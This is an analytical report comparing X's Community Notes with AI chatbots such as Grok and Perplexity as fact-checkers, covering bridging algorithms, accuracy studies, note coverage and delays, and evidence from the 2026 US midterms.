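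The two camps can also share a mistake. If 70% of each side approved of the false note in the example, their agreement would no longer help to identify it as false. Wojcik and colleagues warn that weakly sourced notes can appeal to people by relying on their assumptions. When left and right share an assumption, a bridging algorithm has no disagreement to detect. Breaking news creates a similar risk, because an early casualty figure from a news agency may look reliable to everyone until the agency corrects it.

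Raters don't have to open a note's sources, and a link can make a note look well supported even if the linked page doesn't support it. Wojcik and colleagues cite a study in which professional fact-checkers judged web pages better than historians and students did, apparently because they were more likely to leave the page and check other sources. Raters who skip that step may approve a polite, plausible note from either side of the divide. Complaints about unreliable sources can raise the threshold to 0.50, but only if enough raters notice the problem.

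Even when all these assumptions hold, a lack of agreement is much weaker evidence that a note is false. Suppose that on one bitter subject, right-wing raters approve even accurate notes only 20% of the time. Both raters would then approve an accurate note 14% of the time, as often as the false note, so whether they both approved would no longer help distinguish accurate notes from false ones.

Wojcik and colleagues warned that because their algorithm needs at least a few people on each side who can agree, in an extreme case it might work well only on trivial topics. They added that Birdwatch had so far produced good notes on contentious political and health questions. But the accurate notes on the Los Angeles ballot rumour never got enough support from both sides to appear.

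## How accurate each system is

In theory, notes that both camps approve are more likely to be true. Testing this, or testing Grok's verdicts, requires a set of correct answers to check against. A county's log can settle a dispute about a vote count, but most political claims have no record that everyone accepts, so researchers usually compare both systems with professional fact-checkers.

### Fact-checkers as the answer key

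Fact-checkers often disagree with one another. Renault and colleagues hired three of them to rate 188 posts, and their ratings agreed 59.3% of the time, according to Wack and Warren, who cite the September 2026 version of the study.

The rating scale strongly affects agreement, because one person may rate a claim "Mostly True" and another may rate it "Half True". *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, matched PolitiFact nearly 70% of the time when the only choices were true and false. On PolitiFact's six-point scale, GPT-3 got 47% of the Mostly True claims right and only 10% of the True ones.

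People on one political side may also entirely reject the ratings a study uses to judge accuracy. DeVerna and colleagues scored websites by who had shared their links on Twitter, from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). PolitiFact scored −0.3, so the people sharing its links leaned Democratic. The score doesn't measure the quality of PolitiFact's ratings, but a study that treats those ratings as the truth is unlikely to persuade a reader who distrusts PolitiFact.

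Agreement with a fact-checker is different from accuracy. Suppose every claim is either true or false, and two fact-checkers each get 80% right, with independent mistakes. They will agree 68% of the time, because both are right on 64% of the claims and both are wrong on 4%. A bot that gets 70% right, also with independent mistakes, will agree with either of them 62% of the time. A system that agrees with a fact-checker around 60% of the time can therefore be much more accurate than that, and in this example a ten-point gap in accuracy produces only a six-point gap in agreement.

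### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

Some studies count giving no verdict as the same failure as giving a wrong one. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap came from the Chinese chatbots declining to answer, so a reader who saw only the 53% might wrongly think these chatbots endorsed the false claims that often.

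Excluding unresolved cases can make a system look more accurate than it is. When Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model recheck Grok's verdicts, it couldn't resolve 23 of the 200 "true" verdicts or 22 of the 200 "false" ones. The agreement rates exclude these claims, which may well have been harder than average. The problem is much larger for any accuracy figure for displayed notes, because it omits every post on which raters deadlocked.

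### How often the bots match fact-checkers

The February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?* compared Grok and Perplexity with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity agreed with them 57.7% of the time, both significantly less than the 64.0% of the time that the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

In the September version, with 188 posts, the gap nearly disappeared. Grok 3, a model from early 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. More than half of the narrowing occurred because the fact-checkers agreed with one another less often than in the smaller sample. The two Grok figures may also be for different systems. The earlier one is for the public bot, and versions of Grok accessed through the API had already done better than the bot in the February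 study.

The newer result suggests that Grok 3 agreed with a typical fact-checker about as closely as another fact-checker would. Its mistakes could still do more damage, because if Grok is systematically wrong about something, it can repeat the same error to everyone who asks. Three fact-checkers working separately will make some different mistakes, which an editor or a second opinion can catch.

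Grok and Perplexity directly contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts that both rated. If each of the claims in dispute was either true or false, one bot was wrong each time, so their error rates on the posts both rated must add up to at least 13.6%. This minimum doesn't depend on fact-checkers' verdicts. The bots agreed on 52.6% of posts, but that doesn't limit how often they were wrong, because both could have relied on the same bad source.

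Grok doesn't seem to favour "true" or "false" much more than Perplexity does. Wack and Warren estimate that replacing Grok's judgments with Perplexity's would lower the share of posts rated true only from 51.4% to 50.2%.

Researchers also have to decide what Grok's verdict was, which can be difficult. Two people who read 100 of its replies for Wack and Warren put 84% of them in the same category. They almost never disagreed about whether a reply meant "true" or "false", but they sometimes disagreed about which replies were mixed.

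### What the PolitiFact test measured

DeVerna and colleagues ran a much larger test, the Stanford-led trial of 15 models. It covered models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, but not Grok. The dated versions run from July 2024 to March 2025. Each model had to predict PolitiFact's rating of a claim on the six-point scale, or answer that it lacked enough information. The main comparison used 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and October 2024.

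The test used macro F1, a score from 0 to 1. For each of the six labels, it combines the share of the model's uses of that label that matched PolitiFact's rating with the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model matched. It then averages the six results, so a model can't score well by getting only the common labels right.

Models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Those that wrote out intermediate reasoning scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, to about 0.77, but Google's models did worse with search. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave a link in only 14 of its more than 6,000 answers.

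GPT-4o's improvement is less impressive because PolitiFact's ratings were already online. In 46% of its answers with search, GPT-4o linked to the exact article in which PolitiFact had rated the claim, so the test partly measured whether the model could find the published rating.

The trial with curated evidence has the same weakness, but more severely. The researchers used an older model to summarise more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles, then gave each tested model the summaries closest to the claim. When a model received six summaries, the right one was among them 98% of the time. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 without summaries to 0.90 in the best setup.

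Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could have scored 0.90 by recognising the matching article and copying the label, without weighing any evidence. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for these models is access to the right information, rather than reasoning. Their results are consistent with that, but giving the models the evidence without the verdict would test their reasoning better.

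An earlier experiment came closer to this. In *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), Dorian Quelle and Alexandre Bovet let GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 search Google but removed every PolitiFact page from the results. According to DeVerna and colleagues, the models' accuracy on the six-point scale was low and inconsistent, ranging from 0% to 86%. Models have improved so much since 2023 that these results are a poor guide to current ones, but removing PolitiFact pages is still a good precaution.

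### Breaking news

An assistant with web search can do well on claims that fact-checkers have already covered, because it can find their work. In the first hours of a story, that work does not exist yet. DeVerna and colleagues did not test this situation, but DFRLab observed it during the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, when Grok answered hundreds of questions about the fake airport video.

Of Grok's early replies, 31% placed the damage in Tel Aviv and about 3% accepted it as real but named another airport, for a total of 34%. About two-thirds of the replies didn't endorse the footage, even without a Community Note to consult. When the person who posted the video tagged Grok, it told him that the footage was probably fabricated, but some of the people who asked later got the wrong answer.

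Grok's answers improved once it could cite the note, but DFRLab gives no error rate for the later replies, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The crowd system helped correct the AI assistant here because the note described in text what Grok had often failed to detect in the video.

Good sources don't always prevent such mistakes. Another AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, and Grok told several users that it appeared real, citing CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets' accurate reports that Iran had struck Israel made the fake footage plausible but couldn't show that it was genuine.

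Newer models made similar mistakes in 2026. In February, Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims just before publishing its own article on each one. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 of them before its article was published. Of those 33, 27 involved images or video, such as an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window that Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all called real. Grok appeared in 23 of the 33 and ChatGPT in nine.

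These counts can't give an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions the models answered correctly. It also chose claims it was about to debunk, which tests whether a chatbot accepts falsehoods but shows little about whether it rejects true claims. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had sent links to social media posts instead of the actual images and videos. That difference could matter a great deal for errors about what a picture shows.

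### Tests of newer models

Other tests from 2026 give very different impressions of how reliable chatbots are. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a Forum AI study that used more than 3,100 news questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an August experiment with NewsGuard. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* presents the first results from the organization's new regular benchmark.

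| Test | Systems | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | Any factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% of answers |
| NewsGuard, in Lin and Blachez | Ten Western chatbots | Failure to debunk a pro-China false claim | 24% of the time |
| NPR and NewsGuard | Popular chatbots and AI search summaries | Response to falsehoods spread by foreign states | Both mostly pushed back; the summaries did worse |
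| Full Fact benchmark | Several leading chatbots | Answers to 22 questions, repeated daily for ten weeks | Reliable on many questions, with recurring weaknesses |

The results differ partly because the tests count different things. Forum AI would count a wrong date as an error even if the chatbot correctly rejected the rumour it was asked about. Its most quoted figure, 90%, is the share of election answers that failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so it doesn't show how many verdicts were wrong.

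In Full Fact's benchmark, no chatbot repeated the central falsehood in the more sensitive civic questions. The chatbots more often presented outdated information as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. One reason they did better than in Full Fact's other trial, which used rumours that were still spreading, may be that many of the benchmark questions concern settled law and policy, such as voter ID, on which official information exists.

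Together, these tests suggest that chatbots are fairly good at rejecting well-known falsehoods but much less reliable on fresh images and videos. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* by Glauser (2026), Cameron Martel, a misinformation researcher at Johns Hopkins University, says that AI is very helpful against often-repeated myths but that language models have no existing knowledge of events that are still unfolding.

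### How accurate the notes are

The best-known audit of Community Notes, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2024, rated 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate. Vaccines are a favourable subject for such a test because clinical trials and health agencies provide much of the evidence needed to check a note, and note writers can link to it. A claim about last night's vote count or a politician's motives may have no comparable evidence.

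An accurate note can also be the wrong response to a post, because the post may not have been misleading. Partisan arguments are often about what a post implies, so a high score for factual accuracy would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

Experiments offer some reason to trust crowds on political subjects. *Two Fault Lines* cites evidence that a small, politically balanced group of ordinary people can match professional fact-checkers on contested political news. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites several other studies in which crowds did about as well as experts. But Community Notes contributors mostly choose which notes to rate, so a note may not get the balanced group that those results depended on.

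The closest substitute for an audit of political notes on X is a comparison with AI verdicts. According to Glauser, the first version of the study by Renault and colleagues found that the bots called 21% to 28% of posts true even though a Community Note had labeled them misleading. In each case, the note or the bot may have been wrong, or they may have addressed different parts of the post.

Wack and Warren's data show in more detail how notes compare with Grok. Their sample covers many subjects, with politics and war among the largest. These figures are for posts to which Grok gave a true or false verdict:

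| | Grok judged the post true | Grok judged the post false |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote a note calling the post misleading | 10.0% | 25.4% |
| Share of those posts on which such a note was displayed | 15.5% | 27.5% |
| Share of all posts with such a note displayed | 1.6% | 7.0% |

Grok judged about half of all these posts true, compared with about 29% of posts that contributors had criticised in a note and a little under 20% of posts with a displayed note. If Grok's verdicts were mostly right, the note writers chose misleading posts more often than accurate ones, and the rating process then removed some of their mistakes. This is modest evidence that bridging selects for accuracy as well as agreement. The rating process also kept the false note about the "No Kings" protest from public display.

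The nearly 20% of displayed notes that still conflict with Grok's verdicts aren't necessarily wrong. An AI model that coded the notes for Wack and Warren classified 37.4% of the displayed notes on posts Grok had judged true as correcting the framing, adding context or pointing out that the information was old, without disputing the central claim. Some of the other conflicts must be Grok's mistakes, since Perplexity disagreed with about one in six of its "true" verdicts.

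Grok could rarely have copied its verdict from a displayed note, because only 5.7% of the posts that eventually had one had it before the first request to Grok. The agreement between the two systems is therefore more informative than it was in the airport case, where Grok was citing the note. It still isn't independent confirmation, because raters may have read Grok's replies, and both systems may have relied on the same news article.

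Notes that never appear are a separate problem from notes that are wrong. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* cites research finding that no correction ever appears on a large majority of misleading posts with accurate notes. In Los Angeles, X did not display the 51 notes debunking the ballot rumour, so an accuracy score leaves them out, although they would have improved it if displayed.

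### What both systems take from fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers supply some of the evidence for both systems. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) examined 664,000 English-language notes written before January 7, 2025, excluding those about spam and advertising and those that called a post accurate. At least 5% linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% for notes with Helpful status and 1% for those with Not Helpful status. An earlier study found only 1.2% overall, possibly because it recognised fewer fact-checking organisations and counted newspapers' fact-checking teams as ordinary news.

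Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely heavily on fact-checkers. Their percentages alone hardly support "heavily", since about 93% of Helpful notes did not link to a fact-checker. Their evidence is stronger for posts connected to a conspiracy theory or a broader false narrative, where notes were about twice as likely to cite a fact-check. Contributors can debunk a miscaptioned photograph by finding the original, but debunking a claim that a vaccine programme is a global plot takes more research than most volunteers will do for a 280-character note.

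Citing a fact-check seems to help a note win approval, although fact-checkers may have covered the easier cases. In a sample of 20,000 notes with at least 50 ratings each, those citing fact-checks generally got higher ratings. Raters were more likely to praise the sources in these notes, but also more likely to call them missing or unreliable, so the same link can apparently reassure some raters and put off others.

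Grok depends on fact-checkers most visibly when news breaks. During the 2026 war with Iran, Grok often cited Factnameh, which published 92 fact-checks and investigations between February 28 and April 8, covering fakes from both supporters and opponents of the Iranian government. ASL19 counted Grok's mentions of Factnameh but did not score Grok's answers, so its figures don't measure how much Factnameh improved Grok's accuracy. ASL19 also observed that Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material.

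The effect is clearer in Full Fact's trial because Full Fact asked each question again after publishing its article. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture or had misread a Green Party campaign video corrected their answers. But two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation from New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

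Because both systems draw on the work of professional fact-checkers, neither can simply replace them. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) argues that notes should complement professional work because volunteers have no common training, method or accountability. Borenstein and colleagues warn that Meta's withdrawal from fact-checking partnerships in the United States threatens fact-checking organisations' finances. If those organisations publish less, note writers and AI assistants will both have less to cite.

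### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would put the same mix of true and false claims to both systems. It should draw them from posts that users have questioned and posts that contributors have criticised, since these two sets of posts overlap little. Grok should confirm a true claim. Community Notes can't display a confirmation, so the right outcome there would be that no note calls the claim misleading.

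Both systems change their answers over time, so researchers could record the results an hour, a day and a week after each post. They would need to ask the public bot on X, as a reader would, and ask it several times, since one reply may not be typical.

The judges should come from both political camps and work from original records wherever possible. If they relied on PolitiFact, they would reward a system for finding PolitiFact's article. They also should not know which system produced an answer or who posted the claim, so someone would have to rewrite the notes and replies in a common format.

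*@Grok Is This True?* found that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. Earlier studies had found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and crowds. The questioned posts from those accounts may have contained more false claims, or the AI systems, fact-checkers and crowds may share a political lean. A shared lean would be less plausible if Republican and Democratic judges reached the same verdicts without knowing the source.

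The results should show right, wrong and missing verdicts separately. Suppose one system judges all 100 claims in a test and gets 80 right, while another judges only ten and gets nine right. The second is more accurate, at 90% against 80%, but it leaves 90 claims without a verdict. The first gives 71 more right verdicts and 19 more wrong ones. It is the better system unless a wrong verdict does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a right verdict does good.

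That ratio would probably differ between a rumour about a celebrity and a false report that polling stations have closed, so researchers should publish the three counts and let readers apply their own ratio. They should also count separately the claims on which the judges split by party, because the test has no agreed correct answer for those.

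## Speed, coverage and the most partisan claims

Most posts that readers doubt never get a visible Community Note, and the notes that do appear usually arrive hours after Grok's reply. But few people see Grok's reply, while a note is shown to everyone who sees the post afterwards. Any comparison of the two should therefore include reach as well as speed.

### The same posts, two systems

Wack and Warren compared how both systems handled the same posts. They started with a random tenth of the replies in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true". They dropped posts that were no longer available and posts that were replies, because contributors rarely write notes on replies. This left 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. They matched these posts with X's October 1, 2026 public release of notes, so every post had at least seven months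 to receive a note.

Grok usually took about a minute to reply, and half of its replies came between 45 and 75 seconds after the request. Wack and Warren recovered an answer for 83% of the posts. Contributors wrote at least one note on 15.6% of the posts, but X displayed a note on only 3.3% (968 posts).

Most of the delay seems to come from rating the notes, not from writing them. The percentages below are cumulative, and the times run from the first request to Grok in the sample:

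| | Before the request | Within an hour | Within a day | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note written (4,565 posts) | 45.5% | 55.2% | 95.9% | 0.5 hours after |
| First note displayed (968 posts) | 5.7% | 11.4% | 82.7% | 7.3 hours after |

Contributors and Grok's users evidently reacted to the same posts at about the same time. The actual wait for a displayed note is probably longer than 7.3 hours, because a one-in-ten sample will often miss the earliest request.

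The 3.3% may be slightly too low because the sample leaves out deleted posts, and people often delete a post after it gets a note. Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job* mentions research that found an 80% rise in deletions.

Contributors concentrate on popular posts. In the most-liked fifth of the sample, they wrote notes on 34.4% of posts and X displayed one on 6.2%. In the least-liked fifth, the figures were 1.2% and 0.1%. Even so, posts with a displayed note received only 5.3% of all the likes in the sample.

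### Half of the doubted posts were accurate

An accurate post needs no corrective note, and about half of Grok's true-or-false verdicts were "true". The fairer measure of coverage is therefore the share of posts judged false that had a displayed note, which was 7.0%.

The even split doesn't depend much on how Wack and Warren counted. Leaving out requests that seemed sarcastic or rhetorical raised the share judged true from 51.4% to 53.2%. Counting each request separately lowered it to 46.9%, because false posts drew more questions. The even split also matches the median guess in a September 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults, which was that Grok answers "true" between 45% and 54% of the time.

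Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm a claim. Across 39 organisations, they rated 8% of claims true, and the share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions sent in by readers, is an exception at 73.7%. This suggests that a service that answers whatever people ask will find many claims true, whether journalists or an AI model do the checking.

Community Notes contributors also wrote 2,981 notes saying that a questioned post was not misleading, 27.3% of all notes in the sample. X displayed none of them, because its rules bar such notes from Helpful status.

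Wack and Warren's data give a reason for caution about displaying confirming notes. Among posts with a true or false verdict from Grok, contributors wrote 1,046 confirming notes on those judged true and 1,037 on those judged false. Critical notes matched Grok's verdicts much better, with 72% of them on posts judged false. Raters also marked confirming notes Helpful slightly more often on posts judged false (62.2% of ratings) than on those judged true (58.6%). These are raw shares, so the bridging algorithm might still separate good confirmations from bad ones, but X would need to test that before displaying any.

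### What a displayed note does

In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) studied how a note affects the post above it. They followed 40,074 posts on which someone had proposed a note between March 16 and June 23, 2023, recording each post's reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes for three weeks.

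X displayed a note on 6,753 of these posts. Posts that got notes may have been more popular to begin with, so the researchers compared each one with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average closely matched the real post's engagement until its note appeared. Their estimate of the note's effect is the gap in engagement between the two over the next 48 hours.

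After a note appeared, reposts fell by 45.7%, likes by 43.5%, replies by 22.9% and views by only 14.0%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour. This makes it less likely that the posts were already fading. The check can't rule out another event at the same time as the note, such as a news outlet publishing a debunking that both discouraged reposts and persuaded raters.

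Over a post's whole life, the fall in reposts was only 11.4%. About three-quarters of the reposts that the average post would have received had already happened when the note appeared, so the note could affect only the last quarter. Early notes did far more:

| Age of the post when the note appeared | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.4% | 24.7% |
| 12–23 hours | 43.3% | 11.9% |
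| 23–47 hours | 38.4% | 4.2% |
| More than 47 hours | 1.5% | 0.03% |

The effect in the last row is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each row covers a quarter of the posts, so half of the notes in this 2023 sample came when the post was at least 23 hours old. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, later found a median delay of 15.6 hours for English-language posts from March 2024 to March 2025 (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025, *The trust-consensus paradox*). The two samples differ too much to show that notes have become faster.

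Other research also finds a large effect. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) summarises a study in Nature Communications of 237,180 posts and their reposts from October 2022 to June 2024. The study found that notes cut later spread by 61.2% on average, though by less on political material. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes cut later reposts by 55.0% on right-leaning posts and by 42.6% on left-leaning ones.

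In the 2023 sample, the average post with a note gained about a million views in the 48 hours after the note appeared. *Asking Grok* found a median of 44 impressions per Grok reply, so matching those views would take about 23,000 replies at that median. This rough comparison overstates the advantage of notes, because a few Grok replies reach far more people than the median and many people who scroll past a note don't read it. But the gap is so wide that an early note on a viral post almost certainly informs more people than Grok's replies to it do.

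But such notes appeared on only 3% of questioned posts. On the other 97%, people could get an answer from Grok but not from Community Notes.

A drop in reposts also doesn't prove that fewer people believed the post. Slaughter and colleagues point out that some users may have still believed it but become reluctant to endorse it in public.

### Where notes get stuck

A false post can lack a displayed note because nobody wrote one, too few people rated it, or the raters disagreed. A note can also be displayed at first and later lose the status that kept it visible. The mix of causes varies by event.

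Sometimes nobody writes a note. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump on July 13, 2024, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 high-engagement posts with false claims about who the gunman was. Just over 20% had a displayed note, and fewer than 15% of the rest had a proposed one. In a second sample, of 50 posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, 10% had a displayed note, with a median delay of 46 hours. Half of the remaining posts had a proposed note that didn't gain enough support. The researchers chose popular posts by hand, so the percentages apply only to prominent false claims during a crisis.

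A shortage of ratings affects few critical notes, at least on posts that people ask Grok about. In Wack and Warren's data, 91.1% of the critical notes on posts judged false had at least five ratings, and the median note had 45. These totals don't show how the raters divide, so a note with 45 ratings could still have too few from one camp.

Disagreement looks more important. Raters marked those notes Helpful 54.7% of the time and Not Helpful 43.0% of the time, so very few chose the middle option. ISD found something similar in the 25 most-rated notes about the 2024 US election. Its analysts considered 11 accurate, necessary and within X's standards, but only two were on public display. The most-rated notes are probably also among the most disputed, so this sample shows how the system handles its hardest cases.

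Wack and Warren's breakdown by topic shows how far politics differs from other subjects:

| Topic | Posts | With any note | With a displayed note | Displayed, among posts judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and government | 4,378 | 20.2% | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| War and geopolitics | 4,530 | 15.5% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| Health and medicine | 723 | 21.7% | 4.7% | 8.4% |
| Technology and AI | 1,075 | 15.2% | 5.1% | 10.0% |
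| All posts | 29,294 | 15.6% | 3.3% | 7.0% |

Contributors write about politics more than most subjects, but only about 13% of political posts with a note had one displayed, compared with about 34% of technology posts. If political posts attract more confirming notes, which can't be displayed, that could explain part of the gap. The topics are also approximate, because a program assigned them by keyword and left 41% of posts unclassified.

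Coverage has wide gaps on every subject, but they are worse for politics. As the last column shows, false political posts were about half as likely as false technology posts to have a displayed note, but nine in ten false technology posts had none.

### Notes that appear and then vanish

Some notes gain cross-party support and then lose it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 437,396 notes written between late 2022 and mid-2024, with about 35 million ratings. X displayed 43,782 of them (10.0%). Of those, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost Helpful status and were no longer shown. About 7% of all the notes were displayed and stayed up.

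Notes on political posts had roughly 18% higher odds of disappearing than notes on other posts. The odds were about 17% higher for notes on health posts and about 31% lower for notes on science posts. Notes also disappeared more often from posts by left-leaning authors and from posts by accounts with many followers, where a correction would reach the most people.

To find out why, Chuai and colleagues compared ratings in the four hours before a note first appeared with those in the four hours after. They sorted raters by how closely their past ratings matched those of the note's writer. The volume of ratings rose by 89.5% for notes that later vanished and by 17.3% for notes that lasted. Once a note was public, raters who usually agreed with its writer became more favourable and those who usually disagreed became less favourable. This split was wider for notes that later vanished.

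The opposed raters supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in those eight hours. When Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without those ratings, scores rose more for the notes that had disappeared than for the notes that had lasted. They conclude that notes disappear mostly because of partisan or strategic rating, and seldom because of poor quality.

The rerun can't establish this, since removing a note's critics usually raises its score whether or not they were right. The evidence on sources is more helpful. Opposed raters turned against notes that cited high-quality websites, which is hard to explain if they were defending accuracy. They also turned against notes that cited left-leaning or unbiased sites, but showed no clear change in how they rated notes that cited right-leaning ones.

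Some notes may lose their status for a more innocent reason. Before a note appears, only a limited group of contributors rates it. Once it is displayed, people who follow the post's author also rate it, and they may notice a mistake or know a relevant fact. A note that loses its status this way never had the broad support that its first ratings suggested. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated voting in their data. Simulations suggest that even a small group of biased raters can suppress helpful notes.

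### The 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 gave researchers new evidence, though each of them selected posts or notes in a different way.

DiResta found the 29 Los Angeles posts by searching X's public data for every note about the ballot rumour. NoteTracker, a dashboard run by Toronto Metropolitan University, separates notes that lack ratings from notes on which raters disagree. It showed that raters disagreed on nearly all of the 60 notes.

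DiResta thinks that a camp with a strong motive to believe a rumour can in effect veto a basic fact-check. She also considers a less political explanation, that people tend to rate notes on posts they have seen, so a rumour that circulates within one camp may attract too few raters from the other. She doubts that this was decisive here, because the posts had millions of views and many people were arguing against the claim on X. Her evidence fits a veto better than a shortage of raters, but she didn't analyse how individual raters usually vote. She also chose the case because the notes had failed, so it can't show how often such deadlocks happen.

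NewsGuard's sample covers more claims. It consists of posts that spread midterm falsehoods NewsGuard had already identified, and 93.1% of them had no note. The AFP news agency reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that 13 posts did have a note. EconoTimes pointed out that AFP gave neither the sample size nor the dates. If those 13 posts were the other 6.9%, the sample contained about 188 posts.

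According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), posts spreading 23 of 27 viral falsehoods went unflagged. If so, the 13 notes all concerned the other four claims, and whether a post got a note depended heavily on which claim it spread. Musk's account had promoted at least four false claims about the midterms, and none of those posts had a note.

NewsGuard's result is close to normal, not a breakdown specific to the election. In a sample built in an entirely different way, only 5.5% of the political posts that Grok judged false in early 2026 had a displayed note.

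An older figure is much higher than NewsGuard's 6.9%. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, had examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 election. X did not display accurate notes on 209 of them (74%), which leaves 26% with a displayed note. If the group counted only posts on which someone had already proposed an accurate note, its figure can't be compared with NewsGuard's. It would instead resemble Wack and Warren's finding that a critical note was displayed on 27.5% of the posts judged false on which someone had written one.

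Meta's system also covered its first nationwide US vote. Meta publishes only a page of recent notes, so for *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) used the data feed behind that page to collect 6,519 displayed notes from Facebook, Instagram and Threads between October 4 and November 3. He probably captured most displayed notes, since his average of about 210 a day is close to the 240 that Meta gave him. An AI model classified 1,669 of the notes (about a quarter) as political, and he agreed with 90% of the classifications he checked.

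Meta's bridging system approved more than 50 political notes a day in the month before the election. Some corrected false posts by politicians, which Meta used to forbid its fact-checking partners from flagging. But Mantzarlis found that many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of fact-checks, so agreement among raters didn't ensure that a note addressed a false claim. He had no data on rejected notes or on false posts without notes, so Meta's coverage remains unknown.

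| Sample | How the posts or notes were chosen | Size | Share of posts with a displayed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wack and Warren, political posts | Random tenth of "is this true" requests to Grok | 4,378 posts | 2.7% |
| DiResta | All notes found on one false rumour | 29 posts | 0% |
| NewsGuard, in The Straits Times | Posts spreading midterm claims already identified as false | About 188 posts (inferred) | 6.9% |
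| Mantzarlis | Notes that Meta had already displayed | 6,519 notes | Unknown |

### Is silence a failure or restraint?

Critics regard the missing notes as a failure. Shortly before the midterms, Will Oremus wrote in The Atlantic that Community Notes was "stubbornly incapable" of addressing most election falsehoods, even after X added AI note writers, a passage quoted in Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026). Meta's Oversight Board has said that crowd notes are not an adequate replacement for fact-checking, according to The Straits Times.

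The defence of Community Notes is that it keeps the trust of both camps by not showing notes when they disagree. Engadget reported that Keith Coleman, who oversees the programme at X, answered criticism during the 2024 campaign by arguing that notes are effective because of their quality. De la Fuente and colleagues argue, without testing it, that although people across the political spectrum appear to trust notes, confidence in the whole programme might fall if X applied them more often to controversial posts.

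Some false posts go uncorrected because nobody proposes a note. Only 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false had a proposed note calling them misleading, so about three-quarters would have had no correction even if X had displayed every such note regardless of its ratings. Programs that write notes faster could help, but raters would still have to agree on the notes. AI bots wrote 13 of the notes that debunked the Los Angeles rumour, and those didn't appear either.

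The argument about restraint concerns the remaining gap between the 25.4% of false posts with a critical note and the 7.0% with one on display. Displaying every critical note in Wack and Warren's sample would have put notes on about 1,700 more posts that Grok rated false and about 830 more that it rated true. On these figures, holding the notes back was worthwhile only if a wrong note does more than about twice as much harm as a right one does good. X could also lower the threshold slightly, which would mainly add notes that had come close to passing, and those may be more accurate than the rest.

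This calculation covers only the post in question, but defenders of restraint worry more about how a disputed note affects people's trust in later ones. Their best evidence is the 2021 survey by Wojcik and colleagues, in which notes chosen by bridging reduced agreement with misleading posts nearly twice as much as notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Notes that only one camp approves may therefore persuade fewer people, though the survey didn't follow participants long enough to show whether disputed notes damaged trust in other notes.

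The same problem limits how far the research on reposts applies to Los Angeles. Slaughter and colleagues found large effects on right-leaning posts, but every note they studied had support from both camps. Nobody knows whether a note that Pratt's supporters had rejected would have reduced their sharing. DiResta believes that some people now see agreement among sources as proof of a conspiracy, and that no correction system can reach them. A note could still have helped readers who had seen only the screenshot and had no settled view.

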